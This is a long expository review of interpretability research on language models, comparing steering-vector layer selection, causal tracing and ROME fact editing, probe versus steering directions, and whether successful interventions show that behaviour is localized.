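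In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the problem was the choice of goal, which was to suppress premature heartbeats. Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that people who had frequent premature beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. CAST first gave patients the drugs, then randomised only those whose premature beats the drugs had suppressed. The rule "to suppress premature beats, give this drug" had therefore already worked for everyone in the main comparison.

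In the trial, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed premature beats, as doctors intended, but more than doubled the death rate. In Woodward's terms, they were not a clean intervention on premature beats, because they also slow the electrical signal through the heart, which can trigger fatal rhythms by a separate route. The trial therefore leaves open whether premature beats are harmful in themselves.

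The doctors in CAST had a plausible explanation for using the drugs, although the trial is sometimes cited as a warning against acting without understanding. A better account of what the drugs do to damaged heart muscle might have made them hesitate, but they learned that the drugs were harmful by counting deaths instead of heartbeats. A developer who tests an anti-sycophancy vector by counting phrases such as "great question" is like a cardiologist counting heartbeats, because the model could drop the compliments and still endorse its users' mistakes.

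### From "steer at a middle layer" to a measurement

When steering a model, developers who don't want to search every layer often choose one near the middle. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this rule of thumb on concepts with one-word answers and proposed a measurement to replace it.

The measurement uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final readout (the step that scores every possible next token) to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there and then. For a set of prompts with known answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", Billa defines linear accessibility at layer ℓ as:

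A_lin(ℓ) = (prompts whose top-scoring token at layer ℓ is the correct answer) / (all prompts)

If the lens gives the right answer to 41 of 100 prompts at some layer, A_lin is 0.41 at that layer. Calculating it requires no training and only one run of the model per prompt. Billa recommends steering at the layer where A_lin peaks, and expects that a difference-of-means vector will have a negligible effect if the peak is below 0.05 and will probably work if it is above 0.1.

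On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all five of the original concept families (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies) and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Accordingly, steering at the middle layer, 13, had no effect on four families and raised the probability of the target answer by only 0.006 for arithmetic. In another test, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". The completions did not change at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

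Billa built 25 families of two-answer questions with matching templates to find out which concepts can be steered, and could analyse 24 of the families. Across five models, the correlation between a concept's peak A_lin and the largest rise in target probability ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that both measures put the concepts in the same order. Within a concept, the correlation between A_lin and the steering effect across layers ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

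Continent fits the rule well. On Llama-8B its A_lin peaks at 0.70, and steering raises the probability of the target continent by 0.77. Parity (whether a number is odd or even) is harder to reconcile with the rule. Billa first cites it as a confirmation, with a peak of 0.02 and no steering effect. On Gemma-2-2B, however, parity peaks at 0.265, well above the recommended threshold, and steering still does almost nothing. The last column of the table gives the target word's rank among about 256,000 tokens when the readout is applied to the steering vector itself.

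| Concept on Gemma-2-2B | Peak A_lin | Largest rise in target probability | Rank of target word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent (Europe/Asia) | 0.411 | 0.198 | 3 |
| Phase (solid/liquid) | 0.210 | 0.146 | 1 |
| Time of day (day/night) | 0.131 | 0.064 | 1 |
| Parity (even/odd) | 0.265 | 0.006 | 15,198 |
| Origin (natural/artificial) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 220,916 |

The headline correlations are strong partly because some concepts score zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation stays high on Llama-8B (0.84) and both Qwen models (0.86 and 0.93), but falls to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. On those two models, A_lin is better at predicting whether steering will work than how well it will work. The correlations also depend on the controlled design, which uses matched concepts. When Billa compared the original five families, which differ in format and number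 of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A developer's own concepts are more likely to resemble those mixed families than the matched concepts.

A much simpler rule, always steering Gemma-2-2B at its next-to-last layer, would also have captured most of the gain from choosing a layer. It gave essentially the best possible effect for three of the five families, 92% of that effect for arithmetic and 79% for geography. For this model and these tasks, most of the improvement therefore comes from steering at a late layer instead of a middle one. The measurement is more clearly useful for screening out concepts that won't respond at any layer.

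Steering in late layers is not a universal rule either. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa found that steering against refusal worked from the middle layer onwards. Refusal is a general way of responding, and A_lin measures only particular next words, such as "Asia". The old rule probably spread because people had tried it on behaviours where it worked.

### Predictors of reliability

For broader behaviours, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds two geometric properties of the training activations that predict how well steering will work. It tests Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering works well on some of these datasets, but on others it has little effect or pushes many answers the wrong way.

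The first is directional agreement. Each pair of contrasting prompts gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement is high if the differences point in roughly the same direction as the average. If two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with it. If the pairs gave (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average would be (1, 0) and the similarity only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The second average represents both differences poorly, and the thesis finds that vectors of this kind steer less reliably.

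The other predictor is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. Steering tends to be reliable when the positive examples lie at one end of that line and the negative ones at the other, and less reliable when they overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes separability as both an empirical predictor of success and a conceptual explanation of it.

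It is important that the separation is along the steering vector. Billa also trained classifiers that could use any direction in the stream, and they distinguished the two groups with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. With 2,304 dimensions, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups.

### Is a predictor an explanation?

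A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle up won't prevent the storm, because both the reading and the storm depend on air pressure. Woodward's test for a predictor of steering success is therefore whether changing the predictor would change how well steering works.

A developer could test whether directional agreement affects steering by discarding the training pairs that disagree with the average and computing v again, which would raise agreement by construction. If steering then became more reliable, agreement among the training pairs would be part of the cause. If it didn't, low agreement would be more like the barometer, a sign that the model has no single direction for the behaviour, which no selection of examples can fix.

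*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions, yet they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that the behaviour matters more than the prompts. The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. If that is right, low agreement and poor separability accompany unreliable steering without causing it, and the shape of the representation is the explanation. This conclusion is inferred from correlations, since nobody in this comparison changed the shape and tested whether reliability changed too.

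Billa goes further towards a mechanism by following the steering vector through the readout. If C is the readout and d the steering vector, then approximately:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Adding d to the stream therefore adds C(d) to the token scores. Suppose only two words matter, and the model gives "Europe" a score of 2 and "Asia" a score of 1. The probability of "Asia" is e¹/(e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27. If C(d) lowers the score of "Europe" by 1 and raises that of "Asia" by 2, the scores become 1 and 3, and the probability of "Asia" rises to e³/(e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.88. If C(d) mainly raises the scores of unrelated words, the probability of "Asia" does not rise.

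This account explains the parity result, which A_lin alone predicts incorrectly. The lens can often recover the right answer from the stream, but the average difference between odd and even prompts doesn't point towards the word "odd", which ranks about 15,000th when the readout is applied to that difference. The account also fits the results of Bhalla and colleagues, whose two best methods raised a word's score directly and converted the result back into an activation.

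Yet the explanation predicts the steering effect less well than the measurement it is supposed to explain. The score that C(d) gives to the target word correlates with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 across three models, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for A_lin. Billa suggests that A_lin captures more of how the model organises the concept as a whole. Another likely reason is that the formula leaves out the layers between the intervention and the output, which can strengthen, weaken or redirect what the developer added. This omission matters little at layer 22 of 26, but at layer 13 half of the model still processes the result.

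Billa's explanation of another exception is less convincing. Gender has a peak A_lin of about 0.50 on Gemma-2-2B, but steering towards "she" raised that word's probability by only 0.012. Billa suggests this is because the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But the probability could still have risen by about 0.6, and the rise for gender is given as 0.151 in the full list of concept families.

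A developer who only wants to choose a layer can use A_lin and ignore the formula. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability, who judge research by measurable progress on practical tasks, might recommend this. The formula becomes useful when A_lin is misleading. With parity, A_lin indicates that steering should work, but the vector fails, and she may be inclined to raise α or try a neighbouring layer. Applying the readout to the vector shows that it points toward the wrong words, so she should look for a different direction first.

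## Whether knowing where information sits tells you where to intervene

Billa's measurement helps developers choose a layer for steering. People who edit facts also have to choose a layer, and they have usually reasoned that if the model stores a fact at a particular layer, that layer is the best place to replace it.

The best place to edit a fact in a transformer depends on what the rest of the model does with the change, as well as on where the fact is stored. Every layer after the one that stores the fact also adds to the residual stream and could counteract that layer's contribution.

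Saying that a model stores a fact at layer L could mean that a classifier can read the fact from the activations there, that altering those activations changes the answer, or that editing the weights there changes the answer without much damage elsewhere. Each claim needs its own experiment, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Causal tracing

The best-known evidence about storage comes from tampering with activations. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that also introduced ROME. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

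1. In the clean run, the researcher records every activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, she adds the same noise but overwrites one activation, at one layer and token position, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then continue as usual.

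If restoring that activation brings "Seattle" back, the activation carried information that the answer depends on. The tracing effect measures how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

Dividing by P_clean − P_corrupted turns this into a fraction, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring some activation raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.47, the fraction would be (0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.51.

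Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations near the end of the model also had large effects at the last word of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the answer is almost complete by then.

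From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. The range of layers is fairly loose, partly because one MLP layer contributes so little that researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together. A peak "at layer 15" for MLP layers therefore refers to a band of layers around it.

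### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats the second matrix in an MLP layer as a memory. This matrix, W, maps a key vector k to a value vector v = Wk. When the model processes "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower, and the value adds facts about it to the residual stream. To make the model place the tower in Rome, ROME replaces W with a matrix W′ that returns a new value v* for the tower's key k* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

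ROME finds the key by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the keys at the last subject token. It finds the value by optimisation, searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when the MLP layer outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. The new matrix then follows from a formula:

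W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. It directs the change away from common keys. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column vector times a row vector.

A case with two dimensions shows how the formula works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then:

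- The old value is Wk* = (1, 0).
- The required change is Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), because the denominator is 1.
- The added matrix, Λ times (1, 0), has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- The new matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

W′ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as required. It still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1), so a key at right angles to k* keeps its value. But if a key overlaps with k*, its value changes. For the key (0.6, 0.8), the value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Such overlap is one way that editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower could affect what the model says about the Louvre.

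The formula would have worked whatever W contained, because multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), where the Wk* terms cancel and leave v*. If W had been all zeros, the rows of W′ would have been (0, 0) and (1, 0), and W′k* would still be (0, 1). So ROME can write "Rome" into a layer that held nothing about the tower. The edit does need a key that distinguishes the tower from other subjects and a layer whose output can still influence the answer.

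Meng and colleagues partly anticipated this. They conjectured that any MLP layer in the middle range could store any fact equally well, and they tested ROME at one such layer. On 10,000 questions from the zsRE dataset, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of the edited questions and 88.1% of paraphrases. Ordinary finetuning of a single layer reached 99.6% and 82.1%. These results show that editing one layer is enough to change a fact, but not whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit.

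### Testing the inference fact by fact

If the argument about storage is right, facts with strong tracing effects at layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than facts with weak effects there. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, since it had to know a fact for them to locate it. Many of these facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit. Some had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3, and others at layers 16 to 20.

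The researchers then edited each fact at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that seemed from tracing to be stored at that layer tended to be slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also calculated R², the share of the variation in edit scores that a statistical model accounts for. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Combining them gave 0.948, so adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer barely improved the prediction of edit scores.

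ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation behind the 0.947 figure probably comes from failed edits at layer 28. Choosing between layer 6 and layer 13 matters much less than readers might infer from that figure. Tracing also had few failures to predict, because nearly all the other edits succeeded.

The ceiling on the rewrite score can't explain why tracing fails, because tracing does little better on scores that leave more room for failure. For the paraphrase score, R² was 0.279 using the choice of layer, 0.001 using tracing and 0.303 using both. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the three figures were 0.620, 0.003 and 0.629. Within most layers, facts with larger tracing effects scored somewhat lower on this average.

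Hase and colleagues also tested whether their result arose because the model spreads each fact over many layers, so that an edit almost anywhere reaches part of it. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were most concentrated, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak reached half the peak's effect. Adding the tracing effect still raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. They got the same result when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them, and similar results with GPT-2 XL and with zsRE.

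### Edits that resemble tracing

Perhaps tracing fails because it measures how the model recovers a true answer, whereas replacing "Paris" with "Rome" inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, each closer to tracing in some respect. They used ROME, MEMIT across five layers, and finetuning of either one layer or five. The last column of the table gives the largest increase in R² that tracing provided with any of these methods, after accounting for the choice of layer.

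| Editing problem | Goal, for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Largest gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
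| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely even when noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

Fact Erasure is the most surprising failure, since knowing where a fact is ought to help someone remove it. Fact Forcing most resembles tracing, because it uses the same noisy input and aims for the same answer. Tracing helped a little here, raising R² from 0.634 to 0.666 with five-layer finetuning, but by only 0.003 with ROME. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even for this problem Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one.

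### What tracing still gets right

Hase and colleagues treat where information sits and where to edit as different questions, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong about the first. Tracing finds where activations carry information about a fact as the model reads a prompt, while an editor wants to know where a change in weights will alter the answer. An edit can work even in a layer that isn't where most of the information is carried.

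It is still unclear why ROME works so well at layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override information that five or ten others have built up. This is plausible because the layers share a residual stream. However, Hase and colleagues also point out that layers are not freely interchangeable, because a later layer depends on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues assumed the opposite, citing evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Both views could be right if only neighbouring layers can replace each other. Editing scores alone can't show whether ROME overrides the old fact in this way, because that depends on what the edit does inside the model.

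Tracing did better on the choice of token. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than elsewhere. Tracing also helped point researchers to the MLP layers, although it sometimes found large effects in the attention layers too, and it took editing experiments to show that MLP weights were the better target. So the account that led to ROME helped with the choice of token and component, even though its predictions about individual facts and layers failed.

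The evidence also came from only two models, neither with more than six billion parameters, and from short English statements of fact. Hase and colleagues warned that larger models and other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

### Later evidence on choosing a layer

Experiments on newer models have confirmed the choice of token. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They compared two of these masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two conventional models of the same size and depth. In all four, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token and were much weaker at tokens after the subject.

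The evidence on layers was mixed. In LLaDA, edits succeeded most often in the layers with high average tracing effects, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits continued to work well in later layers where tracing effects had fallen. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the choice of tracing method doesn't explain the low correlation. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying every block of four on 500 facts and keeping the best.

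The LLaDA result and that of Hase and colleagues can both hold because they rest on different comparisons. Park and Jo averaged over facts before comparing layers, while Hase and colleagues asked whether differences in tracing effects between facts predicted differences in editing. Suppose that layers 4 to 7 are best for editing nearly every fact in some model, and that average tracing effects also peak there. Average tracing effects would then identify the right region for the model, but someone who edited a particular fact at layer 18 because its own tracing effect peaked there could be choosing the wrong layer.

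Tracing may locate the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, a change of wording moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. Someone using tracing to decide where to edit would have to choose between these layers, even though the edit is meant to change the answer to all the prompts.

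Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) suggest in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* that editors rarely need to locate individual facts. Using a version of ROME on three models and five datasets, they compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The single layer usually came close, often with a rewrite accuracy above 0.95. It differed from one model to another but depended much less on the dataset. The largest gaps appeared on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text:

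| Choice of layer on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

The top row is a generous standard because it comes from trying every layer on each fact and keeping the best one. Tracing does much worse than the best single layer here, but Datta and colleagues also found that it beats choosing a layer at random. Tracing therefore gives some information about a model, though not enough to replace a direct search.

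They propose a faster alternative to that search. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the weights would affect the model's error on the old answer and on the new one. They choose the layer where these two gradients align most strongly. On GPT-2 XL, this layer scored 0.748 on WikiBio, and the calculation was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. The method still uses the model's internals, but it measures sensitivity to weight changes, which is more relevant to editing than the effect of restoring an activation.

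Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) applies it to six models to justify its editing targets, and reports that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three choices of layer in Gemma3. Editing the last three layers changed the target answer in 94.8% of cases, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. On a stricter test of generalisation, the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3, respectively, but choosing layers for each input lowered the ordinary generalisation score by about two points.

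Tracing may be more useful when the knowledge has several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that a model can express as a formula, a description or a particular instance. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. The editing method applies separate updates to different groups of layers to match this pattern. Dividing an edit between any two places might help, so crediting the tracing results for an improvement would require comparing these edits with the same two updates at other layers.

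### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Developers make a similar inference in steering when they train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations, and use its direction as a steering vector because it detects the concept very well. This assumes that the model represents the concept along that direction, but the direction that detects a concept best is often not the best one for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) named this the predict/control discrepancy in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* and listed four earlier papers that had reported it.

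A probe can succeed by using anything that correlates with the concept, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average along each of two coordinates. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 9 because it also varies with the topic, while the second has a variance of 1. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its difference divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1/9 and 1, so it relies mostly on the second coordinate.

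Suppose later layers use only the first coordinate to choose an answer. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction moves that coordinate by about 0.11, while a push of the same length along the difference between the group means, (1, 1), moves it by about 0.71. A developer who wants to change the answer needs to move the first coordinate, even though it is noisy and a poor guide to whether a statement is true.

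Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured the discrepancy in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used a family of directions that runs from this kind of probe to the plain difference of means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction takes full account of this variation, as a probe should. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and the direction approaches Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker compared all the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could do better just because the intervention was stronger.

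One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. Yet for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. A developer who chose the more accurate detector would have picked the weaker steering vector in every model.

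For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. The separation between the best probe and the best steering direction was more stable, appearing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They could also predict roughly where steering would peak by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour. This gives a reason for the discrepancy, though their evidence covers only single directions and a few concepts.

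*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) gives a more general reason to be careful with probes. A probe turns an activation into a score, whereas steering adds a displacement to the activation. If we measure a coordinate in units twice as large, the number describing a given displacement halves, but the probe's weight must double to give the same score. The result of adding the probe's weights to an activation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The paper proposes "dual steering", which first converts the activation into the space the probe belongs to.

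Wattenberg and Viégas suggest another possible cause, that a model may represent the same concept in several places. In their hypothetical example, a layer copies information about the previous word into the stream at the current word. The stream could then represent "this word is toxic" along one direction and "the previous word was toxic" along another. A probe trained at the end of a prompt, on a harmless word like "the", might find only the direction for the previous word. Subtracting that direction could have little effect if the model's next word depends more on the direction for the current word.

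A signal that detects a behaviour can also be a poor guide to controlling it because it comes from the wrong point in the response. Many steering vectors are derived from finished text that does or doesn't show a behaviour, but a model that reasons before answering may settle on the behaviour much earlier. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes on final answers and another on the sentences leading up to them, across four models and six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. The probes trained on final answers were poor at predicting behaviour from earlier reasoning. Those trained on the preceding sentences predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy.

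Kortukov and colleagues then used these probes to control the model without adding anything to its activations. At each step, the model writes several candidate next sentences, and the method keeps the one that the probe scores best for the desired behaviour. In a version of Llama trained for reasoning, this reduced choices of immediate reward from 46.2% to 5.1%, or raised them to 88.9% when the researchers reversed the goal. It also damaged the text less than difference-of-means steering did. However, the model has to generate extra sentences, and ordinary steering was stronger for some behaviours in other models. Because the probe only has to rank the candidates, it can be useful even if adding its direction to the activations would do nothing.

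## Whether a successful intervention confirms the explanation behind it

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, from a successful intervention to a claim about the model. If changing the outputs of some attention heads makes a model more truthful, they may conclude that those heads encode truthfulness. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If X encodes behaviour B, then changing X will change B.
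2. Changing X did change B.
3. Therefore, X encodes B.

The conclusion doesn't follow, any more than a wet street proves that it rained. A cleaning lorry could have wetted it. Scientists use arguments of this form all the time, though, because a successful prediction can make an explanation more probable without proving it. Bayes' rule says by how much:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the explanation is true) / P(result if it is false)

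Suppose a developer gives her explanation a 50% chance of being true and expects the intervention to succeed 95% of the time if it is. If the intervention would also succeed 90% of the time when the explanation is false, success raises her odds only to 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, a probability of about 51%. If it would succeed only 5% of the time when the explanation is false, the odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Even if the model's behaviour changes by the same amount in both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how easily the intervention could have succeeded for some other reason. She can estimate this by trying the same intervention where her explanation implies that it should fail.

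### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this estimate for Inference-Time Intervention, which steers attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA test. Following the original method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered each with a difference of means. Judge models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the two scores were multiplied so that a model could not score well by saying nothing.

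They then steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. Steering the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6×10⁻⁸), and steering the random ones often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

However, the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the steering vectors. If truthful and untruthful answers produce similar activations at some head, its probe will be inaccurate and its difference of means will be mostly noise. Steering will then fail at that head even if a better vector would have worked there. So the comparison shows that this method works better at these heads, but it doesn't establish that truthfulness resides in them.

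Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each site by training the model to favour truthful answers over false ones. They first let the training adjust the output matrices of all the attention layers, which gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original recipe. Restricting the edit to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well. But restricting it to the random sets of heads often worked just as well too, so the chosen heads no longer had an advantage.

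Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time, because sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour. Five matched the edit that used every layer, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

If about 21% of heads (5 of 24) pass this test, success at a single head is at most 1/0.21 ≈ 4.8 times as likely when the head encodes truthfulness as when it doesn't. About 213 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 24 is compatible with a true share from about 7% to 42%. Even so, success at one head is some evidence, though weak, that the head encodes truthfulness, while success with 16 heads is almost no evidence. Wang and Veitch draw a slightly stronger conclusion, that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" that a location encodes the behaviour.

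The optimised edit is arguably less local than it sounds. It writes through a single head, but its strength at each token is a learned combination of the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The edit can therefore use information from the other 31 heads, which makes it less surprising that a random head is enough. This affects how we interpret the five heads, but it doesn't restore the original inference, because edits through the chosen heads could use the same information and did no better than edits through random ones.

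The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, although they don't consider this rigorous evidence. They also point out that "localization" has a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense only means that an edit at the location can change the behaviour, which a successful edit shows by definition. In the strong sense, the location must be unique or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads would require localization in the strong sense, because changes elsewhere could otherwise make the model untruthful without being detectable in those heads.

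### A patch that works through an unused route

An intervention can even succeed in a part of the model that normally contributes nothing to the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Researchers who want to find a single direction copy only the part of the activation that lies along it:

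h_patched = h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

Here h is the activation to change, h′ is the activation from the other prompt, and v is a direction of length 1.

One example is a tiny network that returns its input. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third passes the input to the output.

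Suppose we patch a run on the input 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), with values from a run on the input 5, where h′ = (5, 0, 5). Patching along the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Now take v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the disconnected first value with the dormant second value. The difference h′ − h is (4, 0, 4), and its dot product with v is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

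The second patch produces exactly the right output without changing the value that carries the signal. The disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and the dormant value can change the output. The patch connects these two values, creating a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John handed the menu to" with the name that appears only once, "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this information to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had no significant role. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched it for a direction that encodes the order of the names, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a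 direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which the later heads read.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is the part that the three main name-copying heads can't use to compute where to attend.

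| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does not change the output by itself. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space do not affect the output. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

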